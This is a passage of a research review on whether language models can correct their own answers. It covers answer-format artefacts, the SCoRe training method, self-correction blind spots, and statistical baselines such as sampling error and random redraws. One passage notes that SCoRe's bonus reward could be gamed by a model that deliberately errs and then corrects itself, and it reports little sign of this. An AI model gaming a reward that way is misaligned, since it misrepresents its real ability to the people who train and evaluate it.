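| Model | Net change | Content | Format gains | Format losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | +2.0 | −2.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| 2B | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| 4B | +10.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| 9B | +14.5 | +0.7 | 13.8 | 0.0 |

In these four runs, the program could not read 14% to 23% of the initial answers. A larger model is more likely to be right once it states its answer in a readable form, so it gains more from a second attempt even if its answer stays the same. The part of the change that comes from content also improves with model size, but by only 3 points, compared with 12.5 for the net change.

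Chen and colleagues tested this interpretation by forcing every answer to be readable. They kept the text the models had already written before and after the review, added a short request for the final answer, and allowed only valid letters or digits in reply. On MMLU, the 9B model's gain shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points and the 4B model's from 10.5 to 4.8, while the 2B model's gain of 8.0 became a loss of 0.3. In the six combinations where at least 8% of the initial answers had been unreadable, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the net change and its content part. (The paper puts the number of such combinations at eight, but its own table shows six.)

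The remaining gains of about 5 points for the 4B and 9B models could be real improvements on questions where the first answer was cut off, or a side effect of asking for the answer again. Chen and colleagues do not determine which.

The content part shows differences in capability more clearly. On GSM8K, MMLU and ARC, the 0.8B and 2B models typically changed about 11% of their readable answers, and the content part was negative in five of the six model-benchmark combinations. The 4B and 9B models typically changed about 0.5%. This supports the hypothesis that stronger models spoil fewer answers, but it doesn't show that they repair more, because the larger models changed so few. The comparison also rests on only four models from one family, and Chen and colleagues calculate that an exact test on so few models could not give a p-value below one in three.

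There were a few exceptions. The 4B model had a content gain of 3.0 points on TriviaQA, where answers are short free text, and the 9B model gained 2.4 on the HumanEval programming tasks. Gemma 4 12B changed no readable answers in its three tests, so its gains of 0.5 to 4.0 points came entirely from format.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained between 8.0 and 27.5 points in five tests, but none of the gain came from the content of the answers. These results are weaker evidence because between 22% and 49% of the initial answers were unreadable, and the company hosting Hy3 withdrew free access before the tests were complete.

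Answer format can also produce a false loss in accuracy. Chen and colleagues copied a published review method in which the model must put its answer between double hash signs. Qwen3.5 also uses double hash signs for headings, which interfered with the program that extracted the answer. The 9B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.5% to 88.2%, although the part of the change due to content was slightly positive.

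### Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17% to 43%

The largest gain on GSM8K in Zhang's comparison started from an implausibly low score of 17.4%. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its 8-billion-parameter model outperforms others of similar size on GSM8K and scores 68.9% on MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. A model that solves two-thirds of such problems in translation should solve far more than 17.4% of them in English.

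Other models also scored far lower than expected. Qwen2.5-7B started at 21.7% on GSM8K in this comparison, but at 83.6% in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. Initial accuracy here therefore depends heavily on the procedure, so its correlation with net change is hard to interpret as an effect of capability.

Format repair may explain Llama-3.1-8B's gain, but this is an inference, because Zhang does not say how many of the model's initial answers were unreadable. Its low initial accuracy is not enough reason to assume that most were, since Olmo-3-7B also started low, at 40.4%, and only 18 of its 1,319 answers were unreadable.

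The model may instead have given its first answer with little or no written working, or reached a length limit partway through. In the second case, the program might have read an intermediate number as the final answer. Chen and colleagues' method would then count the later correction as a change in content, because both answers were readable, even though the model had not made a mistake. Whichever explanation is right, the procedure probably caused the poor first attempts behind most of the 381 repairs, so they are weak evidence that a small model is good at finding its own errors.

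### The Qwen 2.5 size test

Liu and colleagues added a test of model size to the later version of their paper, using Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models seem better at self-correction, but called the results preliminary and very limited. The table shows accuracy in percent before review and after each of their three prompts. (Two of the MMLU figures after the neutral prompt, for 7B and 14B, are calculated from the reported averages.)

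| Benchmark | Model | Initial | Find problems | Balanced | Neutral | Net change, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3B | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.5 | +0.3 |
| | 7B | 83.6 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.9 | +5.4 |
| | 14B | 74.5 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 88.6 | +14.0 |
| MMLU, two subjects | 3B | 57.3 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 59.0 | +1.7 |
| | 7B | 69.3 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 70.4 | +1.1 |
| | 14B | 66.9 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 71.7 | +4.8 |
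| SVAMP | 3B | 88.3 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | +0.3 |
| | 7B | 87.7 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 91.3 | +3.7 |
| | 14B | 78.0 | 82.0 | 88.3 | 87.7 | +9.7 |

The 14B model gained most on every benchmark, but on both sets of word problems it started about ten points below the 3B model. In a dozen scores in the developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 14B model always beat the 7B, which always beat the 3B. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives 85.7% on GSM8K for Qwen2-7B, an older model with half as many parameters as the 14B. The 14B model's initial accuracy of 74.5% is therefore unlikely to reflect how well it does arithmetic.

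The answer format may explain the low start. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues required the final number in a box, written with a typesetting command, and repeated this instruction when they asked for the revised answer. If the 14B model often left out the box the first time, the scoring program would have marked correct solutions wrong, and the model could have added the box during review. About 185 correct answers fixed this way would account for the entire 14-point gain.

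This is also an inference, since Liu and colleagues do not report unreadable answers for these models, but the pattern of gains fits it. The 14B model gained between 11.6 and 14.0 points on GSM8K under all three prompts, including the "find problems" prompt that had lowered the accuracy of most other models. All three prompts asked again for a boxed answer, so format repair should help under each. The gains were also larger on the word problems than on MMLU, where the answer is a letter.

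After the neutral review, the 14B and 7B models scored almost the same on GSM8K, at 88.6% and 88.9%, so the difference in their net change comes mainly from their initial scores. Counting the missing answer boxes in the original outputs would settle whether answer format explains the gains. Until someone counts them, the test is poor evidence that larger models are better at self-correction.

### Tasks where the answer is easy to check

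The kind of task may matter as much as the model. In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested five models on puzzles and games chosen because reviewing an answer might help. One was the satisfiability task (SAT), in which the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. The other tasks were the BBEH reasoning problems, three word games, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge.

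The table gives scores before and after review. Most are percentages, but Wordle scores run from 0 to 1, and Codenames awards a point for each right word and deducts one for each wrong word.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
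| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

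("Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro on SAT, BBEH and Codenames and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the rest, because Google withdrew the preview version during the experiment.)

Every model improved on SAT, and four of the five gained at least 14 points. Gemini Pro had the highest initial score on every task but gained little on most of them. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had little room to improve, or that it already corrects itself while reasoning towards its first answer. The first explanation fits SAT, where Gemini Pro made only seven errors and corrected them all, but not HLE, where two-thirds of its initial answers were wrong. Its HLE percentages match 17 wrong answers corrected and 15 correct answers made wrong, out of 161 questions.

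The harm and recovery rates, calculated from the paper's percentages, show how the reviews differed.

| Task (harm / recovery, in percent) | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 6 / 50 | 0 / 74 | 1 / 68 | 1 / 58 | 0 / 100 |
| BBEH, short answer | 24 / 15 | 24 / 14 | 7 / 22 | 25 / 24 | 0 / 9 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35 / 12 | 38 / 20 | 8 / 11 | 23 / 27 | 3 / 25 |
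| HLE | 63 / 10 | 77 / 12 | 63 / 17 | 52 / 19 | 27 / 16 |

Gemini Pro had the lowest harm rate on all four tests, tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 on SAT. Its recovery rate was the highest only on SAT, and was the lowest of the five models on the short-answer BBEH problems. The other models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones on HLE. They had so few right answers there that many may have been lucky guesses, which a second attempt would be unlikely to repeat.

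At the other extreme, Mistral Large gained nothing on Wordle because it almost never changed a guess. Stav and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs some ability at a task before it can revise its answers. But a low initial score did not always prevent a gain. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started at 0.09 and tripled its score, changing 45% of its guesses. The Wordle and Hangman prompts also presented the model's own guess as another player's, and models can be more willing to correct a claim when it seems to come from someone else.

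To test whether easy checking explains the gains, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of BBEH problem for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the problem needs. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from review (0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning). Review raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations. Initial accuracy on a kind of problem was almost uncorrelated with the gain (0.05).

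Some of the BBEH gains may come from a difference between the prompts. The initial prompt asked for a short answer or a single letter and did not mention reasoning, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. Writing out its reasoning may have improved the model's second answer, and would help most on the problems that need the most reasoning. On HLE, where both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the five models gained between 1.2 and 7.0 points.

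## Models trained to revise

Yang and colleagues showed with fine-tuned versions of one Llama model that training can change how a model revises its answers without changing its size. Some differences between models that seem to come from capability may therefore come from training. One way to find out is to compare a model before and after it is trained to revise.

### Why examples of corrections were not enough

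Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison at Google DeepMind with two Gemini models that are now several generations old. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH dataset at temperature 0. After the model's initial answer, they told it "There might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct the error, if any.

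The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on two sets of examples. One contained Gemini's own successful revisions, and the other paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem. They also added cases to both sets in which a right answer stayed right. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning instead. The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from the paper's figures, which give changed answers as shares of all problems.

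| Training | Accuracy before → after review | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 → 41.4 | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 → 41.2 | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| The same, plus unchanged right answers | 53.6 → 54.0 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4 → 54.2 | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, plus unchanged right answers | 55.0 → 55.0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0 → 64.4 | 2.3% | 14.5% |

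Supervised fine-tuning never produced a gain of more than 1.8 points. One reason was that the models learned not to change their answers. After the last kind of supervised training, the review changed no answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The other reason was that the examples contained the untrained model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones. With more training on the paired solutions, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in the programming tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs after training on pairs, up from 47.3% before. But when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

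### The two-stage reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and receives a reward for right ones, so it always practises on its current mistakes. It can still learn to repeat its first answer instead of revising it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded right second answers, both answers improved but the difference between them did not grow. A model that gives its best answer first and then repeats it can receive as much reward on the training problems as one that revises well.

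SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can therefore improve its score only by revising. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally greater than 1. If α is 2, two right answers earn 2 points in total, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, two wrong answers earn 0, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one earns −1, which is 3 points less than keeping it.

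Under this reward calculation, a model could get the highest reward by deliberately making a mistake and then correcting it. The results show little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell by only two problems out of 164 on the HumanEval programming tasks.

### What changed in the same model

Training with SCoRe changed the effect of revision on MATH accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Almost all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model did this to 79 of its 263 right answers and corrected 23 errors, while the trained model did it to 7 of 300 and corrected 29. At these rates, revision would neither raise nor lower accuracy if the untrained model started at 24% and the trained one at 86%. A researcher who saw only these rates might well conclude that they came from a weak model and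 a much stronger one.

More than half of the improvement did not require practice in revising. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve only the first answer, the accuracy lost when the model reviewed its answers shrank from 11.2 points to 2.4. The untrained model may have reacted strongly to the review prompt's suggestion that the answer contained an error, and ordinary training on mathematics may have made it less sensitive to that suggestion.

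On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, SCoRe mainly improved the model's ability to fix wrong answers. The recovery rate rose from 17% to 32%, while the harm rate fell from 9% to 6%. The gain from review grew from 3.0 to 12.2 points, although the model was trained on a different set of programming tasks.

The trained model also made better use of extra computation. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, voting among independent answers added 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, revising each once and then voting added 10.5.

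### Phi-3-mini and other small models

In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) trained Phi-3-mini and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on their own corrections. Each model answered factual questions and revised its answers, and the researchers kept the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. They fine-tuned the model on these revisions and repeated the process. They tested the models on 500 questions and counted an answer as right if it contained the expected one.

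When the untrained Phi-3 supplied the initial answers, 29.4% were right, and the trained model's revisions raised this to 37.4%. Qwen started at 21.2% and gained nothing. When the trained model also wrote the initial answers, Phi-3's best score was 39.2% before revision and 39.4% after. Training on corrections had improved the first answers so much that revising them added almost nothing. These are the best scores from several rounds of training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

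A small model may be able to learn to repair errors without learning to find them. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B wrote critiques of their own wrong solutions, using a correct solution as a hint. The researchers kept the critiques that led the model to the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them with the hint removed. A separate verifier then selected which answers to revise. The verifier was either a fine-tuned copy of the small model, GPT-4 or the answer key.

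| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Own verifier | GPT-4 | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 37.2 | +0.3 | +4.2 | +8.8 |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 36.3 | +0.4 | +6.2 | +11.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, easy MATH problems | 23.8 | 0.0 | +2.7 | +7.7 |
| Gemma-7B, easy MATH problems | 27.1 | 0.0 | +12.1 | +17.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, science questions | 65.9 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| Gemma-7B, science questions | 65.0 | +0.2 | +7.8 | +12.3 |

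(The first gain in the last column is calculated from the share of errors repaired.)

When the answer key showed which answers were wrong, training raised the share of GSM8K errors that Llama-2 repaired from 4% to 14%, and Gemma's share from 2% to 17%. But the models could use almost none of this ability when they had to choose for themselves which answers to revise. Only the column for the models' own verifiers measures intrinsic self-correction.

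GPT-3.5 was a mediocre verifier, and using it lowered the accuracy of another version of Llama-2 by 11.2 points, even though it scored higher than Llama's own verifier on a standard measure of verification. Llama's own verifier did little harm because it triggered few revisions. Zhang and colleagues had tuned it, on questions with known answers, to trigger a revision only when its confidence was high enough.

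*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to judge their own solutions helped them do so much more accurately and correct errors partway through their reasoning. Training them only to solve problems improved their judgement very little.

### The same error in the model's own words

In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui tested whether models miss their errors because they lack the knowledge or because they fail to use it. Tsui put the same wrong text either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The models were never asked to review the text. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message must have the knowledge to do so.

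Tsui called the gap a blind spot and calculated it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average share of errors corrected.

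| Errors | In the model's reply | In the reply, followed by "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Planted in GSM8K solutions | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Real model errors in harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The blind spot did not shrink consistently with model size. The next table covers the harder mathematics problems, and most of its gaps are calculated from the success rates.

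| Model | In the user's message | In the model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 71.4% | 9.2% | 87% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% |

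Larger models in each family corrected more of the user's errors, so they had more knowledge, but they did not always apply it to their own replies. Qwen3 32B corrected a third as many of its "own" errors as Qwen3 14B.

Reasoning training had a much clearer effect. Qwen3 14B has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Averaged over the three tests, it corrected 11.7% of the errors in its replies with thinking mode off and 84.3% with it on. With thinking mode off, adding "Wait" raised the rate to 86.8%. Phi-4 corrected 32.5% of errors without "Wait" and 70.1% with it. The latter rate was similar to the 70.7% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason.

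Tsui traces the difference to training data. In five common collections of ordinary training examples, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of this kind cut its blind spot by 76%. The model then corrected 36% of the planted GSM8K errors in its own replies, up from 2%. It also corrected fewer of the user's errors, 56% instead of 65%, so the blind spot shrank by more than the improvement alone would explain.

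Tsui found that the user's errors and the model's own errors produce consistently different activity inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shifting Llama's activity towards the pattern for user errors raised its correction rate on GSM8K from 2% to 26%. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it probably works in another way.

These results are weak evidence of how often "Wait" would help a model in ordinary use. Every reply in the benchmark contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how many correct answers the word would make wrong. The errors also did not come from the models being tested. When Tsui showed small models their own real errors as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them.

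### Recovering from a wrong step

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also planted errors, but near the start of a solution. A model wrote the first 100 tokens, another model changed a number, operation or phrase in them, and the first model continued from there. In a second test, all models continued from the same openings, which another model had written. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

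| Model | GSM8K, no error | Own opening | Shared opening | MATH-500, no error | Own opening | Shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
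| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

QwQ and R1 are reasoning models. When given the same openings on MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ, although neither had reasoning training. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that such training amplifies an ability that strong models already have.

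QwQ did better than both larger models with its own openings, especially on GSM8K, where it solved 66.4% of the problems. With another model's openings, it solved only 24.0%, fewer than either larger model. QwQ often failed to start its usual self-checking when the opening was in an unfamiliar style. Its training seems to have tied its ability to revise to a particular writing style.

Accuracy without an error predicts recovery poorly. On GSM8K, this accuracy ranged only from 88% to 96%, while recovery with the models' own openings ranged from 9% to 89%. Size may explain part of the difference in recovery, but the study did not compare sizes within a family, and R1 is both a reasoning model and by far the largest model.

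### When the first answer has already had a review

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models benefit from reviewing their finished answers. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, applies published correction methods to commonsense, mathematics and programming questions. They conclude that the added review helps reasoning models little and takes more time.

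This conclusion rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy stayed close to its starting level on most tasks. Tie and colleagues classify it as a reasoning model because DeepSeek trained it partly on R1's reasoning, but Tsui grouped a later version with models that had no reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 also had little room to improve on GSM8K and HumanEval, where it started at 95% and 92%.

QwQ's scores in CorrectBench rose considerably on most tasks, but they started implausibly low. It began at 20% on HumanEval and 63% on GSM8K, where Silver and colleagues measured 95% for the preview version. Much of the gain may come from fixing the format of its answers. CorrectBench gives no error bars for the main comparison, which used about 100 questions per task.

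A reasoning model often tries one approach, finds a problem and switches to another before it gives its first answer. A further review measures only what the model can add to those earlier checks, so even a well-measured small gain from it would not show that the model is bad at correcting itself.

Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right in a first draft. The first model submits its drafts as answers, then corrects 22 of its 40 errors during review. The second corrects 20 errors while reasoning, before it answers, so it submits 80 right answers and corrects 2 of the remaining 20 errors during review. Neither changes a right answer to a wrong one, so both end with 82 right. But the researcher would record a recovery rate of 55% for the first model and 10% for the second.

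Revising before answering can also do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tracked the answers reasoning models would have given at successive points in their reasoning, and found that the models often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Stopping at the best moment would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 58.3% to 91.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. By this measure, Qwen3 lost 28% of the right answers it had reached on GPQA and 36% on AIME.

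These scores are upper limits, because choosing the best moment to stop requires the answer key. On a multiple-choice test like GPQA, a model that considers each option in turn will also reach the right one at some point by chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

How much a reasoning model checks its work also depends on what else is in its input. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models started fewer self-checks when given additional context. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of their reasoning on olympiad problems recovered part of the lost accuracy. The same sentence helped more when the researchers removed the extra context and left the reasoning unchanged. The prompt can therefore affect how much self-review goes into a model's initial answer, before a researcher asks for any.

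*AhaPro* (November 2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, can be used to study revision at this earlier stage. It starts where the model's reasoning has run into a conflict, then varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it gets help from an independent search for other answers. This can help distinguish a model that is stuck on its first idea from one that searches too narrowly or one that finds a better answer but does not adopt it.

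## What a comparison between models can and cannot establish

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the neutral review raised GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.5 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.1. GPT-4 was the more capable model, but its larger gain could have come from chance, a poor set of initial answers or some other difference between the two models.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of all the similar questions someone could ask, so a model's score on it partly reflects which questions it contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, for an accuracy p on n questions:

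standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-4's initial accuracy was 81% on 200 questions, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 75.6% to 86.4%. Using all 1,221 questions would have reduced the standard error to 1.1 points.

Harm and recovery rates are less certain because each is calculated from only some of the answers. GPT-4 corrected 7 of its 38 wrong answers on CommonsenseQA, a recovery rate of 18% with a standard error of 6 points. On GSM8K it corrected 3 of 11, or 27%, with a standard error of 13 points. It changed none of its 162 right answers on CommonsenseQA to wrong ones, but a model with a true harm rate of 1.8% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

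Liu and colleagues gave no error bars because they could not afford to repeat the experiments. They reported spending $200 to $300 in total on GPT queries. Published error bars can be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### A paired test of the net change

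Each question has one answer from before the review and one from after, so a test of the net change needs only the answers that switched between right and wrong. If the review had no systematic effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way. If seven answers improved and none worsened, the probability of all seven switches going the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. The test needs both counts rather than just the net change, because twelve improved and five worsened also give a net gain of seven, but a p-value of 0.14.

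The table applies this test to Liu and colleagues' results for the neutral prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Improved | Worsened | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral | 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| CommonsenseQA, Phi-3 | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 12 | 11 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 26 | 11 | 0.020 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |

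In total, 67 answers improved and 28 worsened. If the results were independent, an imbalance this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. They are not quite independent, because the models answered the same questions, but the small average gain in these runs is still hard to attribute to chance.

On GSM8K, Mistral gained 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.5, and GPT-4 gained 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. The difference between these gains is 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, so the results do not show that Mistral benefited more, even though only its gain was significant.

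### Luck in the initial answers

GPT-4's gain on CommonsenseQA is statistically significant in the paired test, but the test treats the initial answers as fixed, and GPT-4's were unusually poor in that run. At the five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, where its initial accuracy was higher, the neutral review changed its accuracy by at most half a point.

Luck in the first score can make it look as if weaker models gain more from review, because an unlucky score tends to rise on a second attempt and a lucky one tends to fall. Suppose several equally capable models answer the same questions, and their reviews amount to answering again. If luck independently gives each score a variance of v, the net change has a variance of 2v and a covariance of −v with the first score. The correlation between initial accuracy and net change is then −v/√(v × 2v), or about −0.71, although review helps none of the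 models. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring capability on one set of answers and reviewing another.

Scores still depend partly on chance when the temperature is set to zero. Miller advises against this setting and gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 1, averaging several answers per question reduces the variance of the overall score by up to two-thirds. Averaging doesn't help at temperature 0, because the model always gives its likelier answer. In practice, Liu and colleagues saw very high variance in GPT-4's answers even at temperature 0.

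Averaging is especially useful when comparing models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems. Comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over many answers can reduce the standard error of their difference to 1 or 2 points.

### Redrawing as a baseline

A model can correct many errors without examining its answers. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 50% chance for each of another 500. It then draws a new answer to each question at random, with the same chances and without using its first answer.

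On the 500 easier questions, the model first gets 450 right and 50 wrong. The second draw changes 45 of the right answers to wrong and 45 of the wrong answers to right. On the 500 harder questions, the model starts with 250 right and 250 wrong, and 125 change in each direction. In total, 170 of the 700 right answers become wrong, a harm rate of 24%, and 170 of the 300 wrong answers become right, a recovery rate of 57%. The expected net change is zero.

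The same holds for any mix of questions. If p is the chance of a right answer to a question, the chance of going from right to wrong is p(1 − p), and the chance of going from wrong to right is (1 − p)p, which is the same. With m as the average of p(1 − p) over all questions and a as initial accuracy, the rates are:

harm rate = m/a

recovery rate = m/(1 − a)

A stronger model can have better rates on both counts without any ability to judge its work.

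| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, easier half | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of a right answer, harder half | 50% | 70% |
| Initial accuracy | 70% | 84% |
| Harm rate from redrawing | 24% | 14% |
| Recovery rate from redrawing | 57% | 72% |

Researchers should therefore compare each model's harm and recovery rates with the rates it would get by redrawing. To do this, they need only several initial answers to each question. If a model answers a question correctly six times out of ten, and two of those ten answers are picked at random, the chance that the first is right and the second is wrong is 6/10 × 4/9, or 27%. Averaging this figure over all questions gives m. For the tasks with written answers, Yang and colleagues collected ten initial answers per question from the open-weight models they tested, so they may already have the data for this calculation.

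Huang and Zhang used this idea, which they call a memoryless redraw, to study how models respond to objections. Without an objection, the models usually changed their answers less often than redrawing would predict, so their earlier answers had some influence. But when the answer in the conversation was one the model rarely gave, an objection moved nine of ten models back towards their usual answer by 33 to 77 percentage points, almost regardless of the objection's content. A capable model's wrong answer may often be a rare one, so an apparent correction may only be a return to its usual answer.

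Tao and colleagues compared self-revision with generating a new answer, over ten runs. None of their five models gained significantly from revision on mathematical or temporal reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly but significantly worse on the mathematical test. When the models guessed the rating that went with a film review, revision made all five significantly less accurate. Tao and colleagues conclude that revision on the reasoning tasks is indistinguishable from generating a new answer, but equal accuracy doesn't establish this. A model that kept every answer would also have a net change of zero, and only the harm and recovery rates can distinguish keeping an answer from generating a new one.

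Asking a model to try again can be a poor substitute for sampling a new answer if the request reveals that the first answer was wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), the researchers told small models that their previous answer was incorrect and asked for the final answer again. The gains were small and inconsistent, and the paper attributes part of them to changes that had little to do with correction. If a question has only two possible answers, telling the model that one is wrong reveals the other.

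### Capability and everything that comes with it

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini came from three companies and differed in size, training data and post-training. Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effects of these differences, because three variables are enough to fit any results from four models exactly. Even if the models ranked in the same order on capability and self-correction, this would be weak evidence of a link between the two. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the orders would match by chance about 4% of the time.

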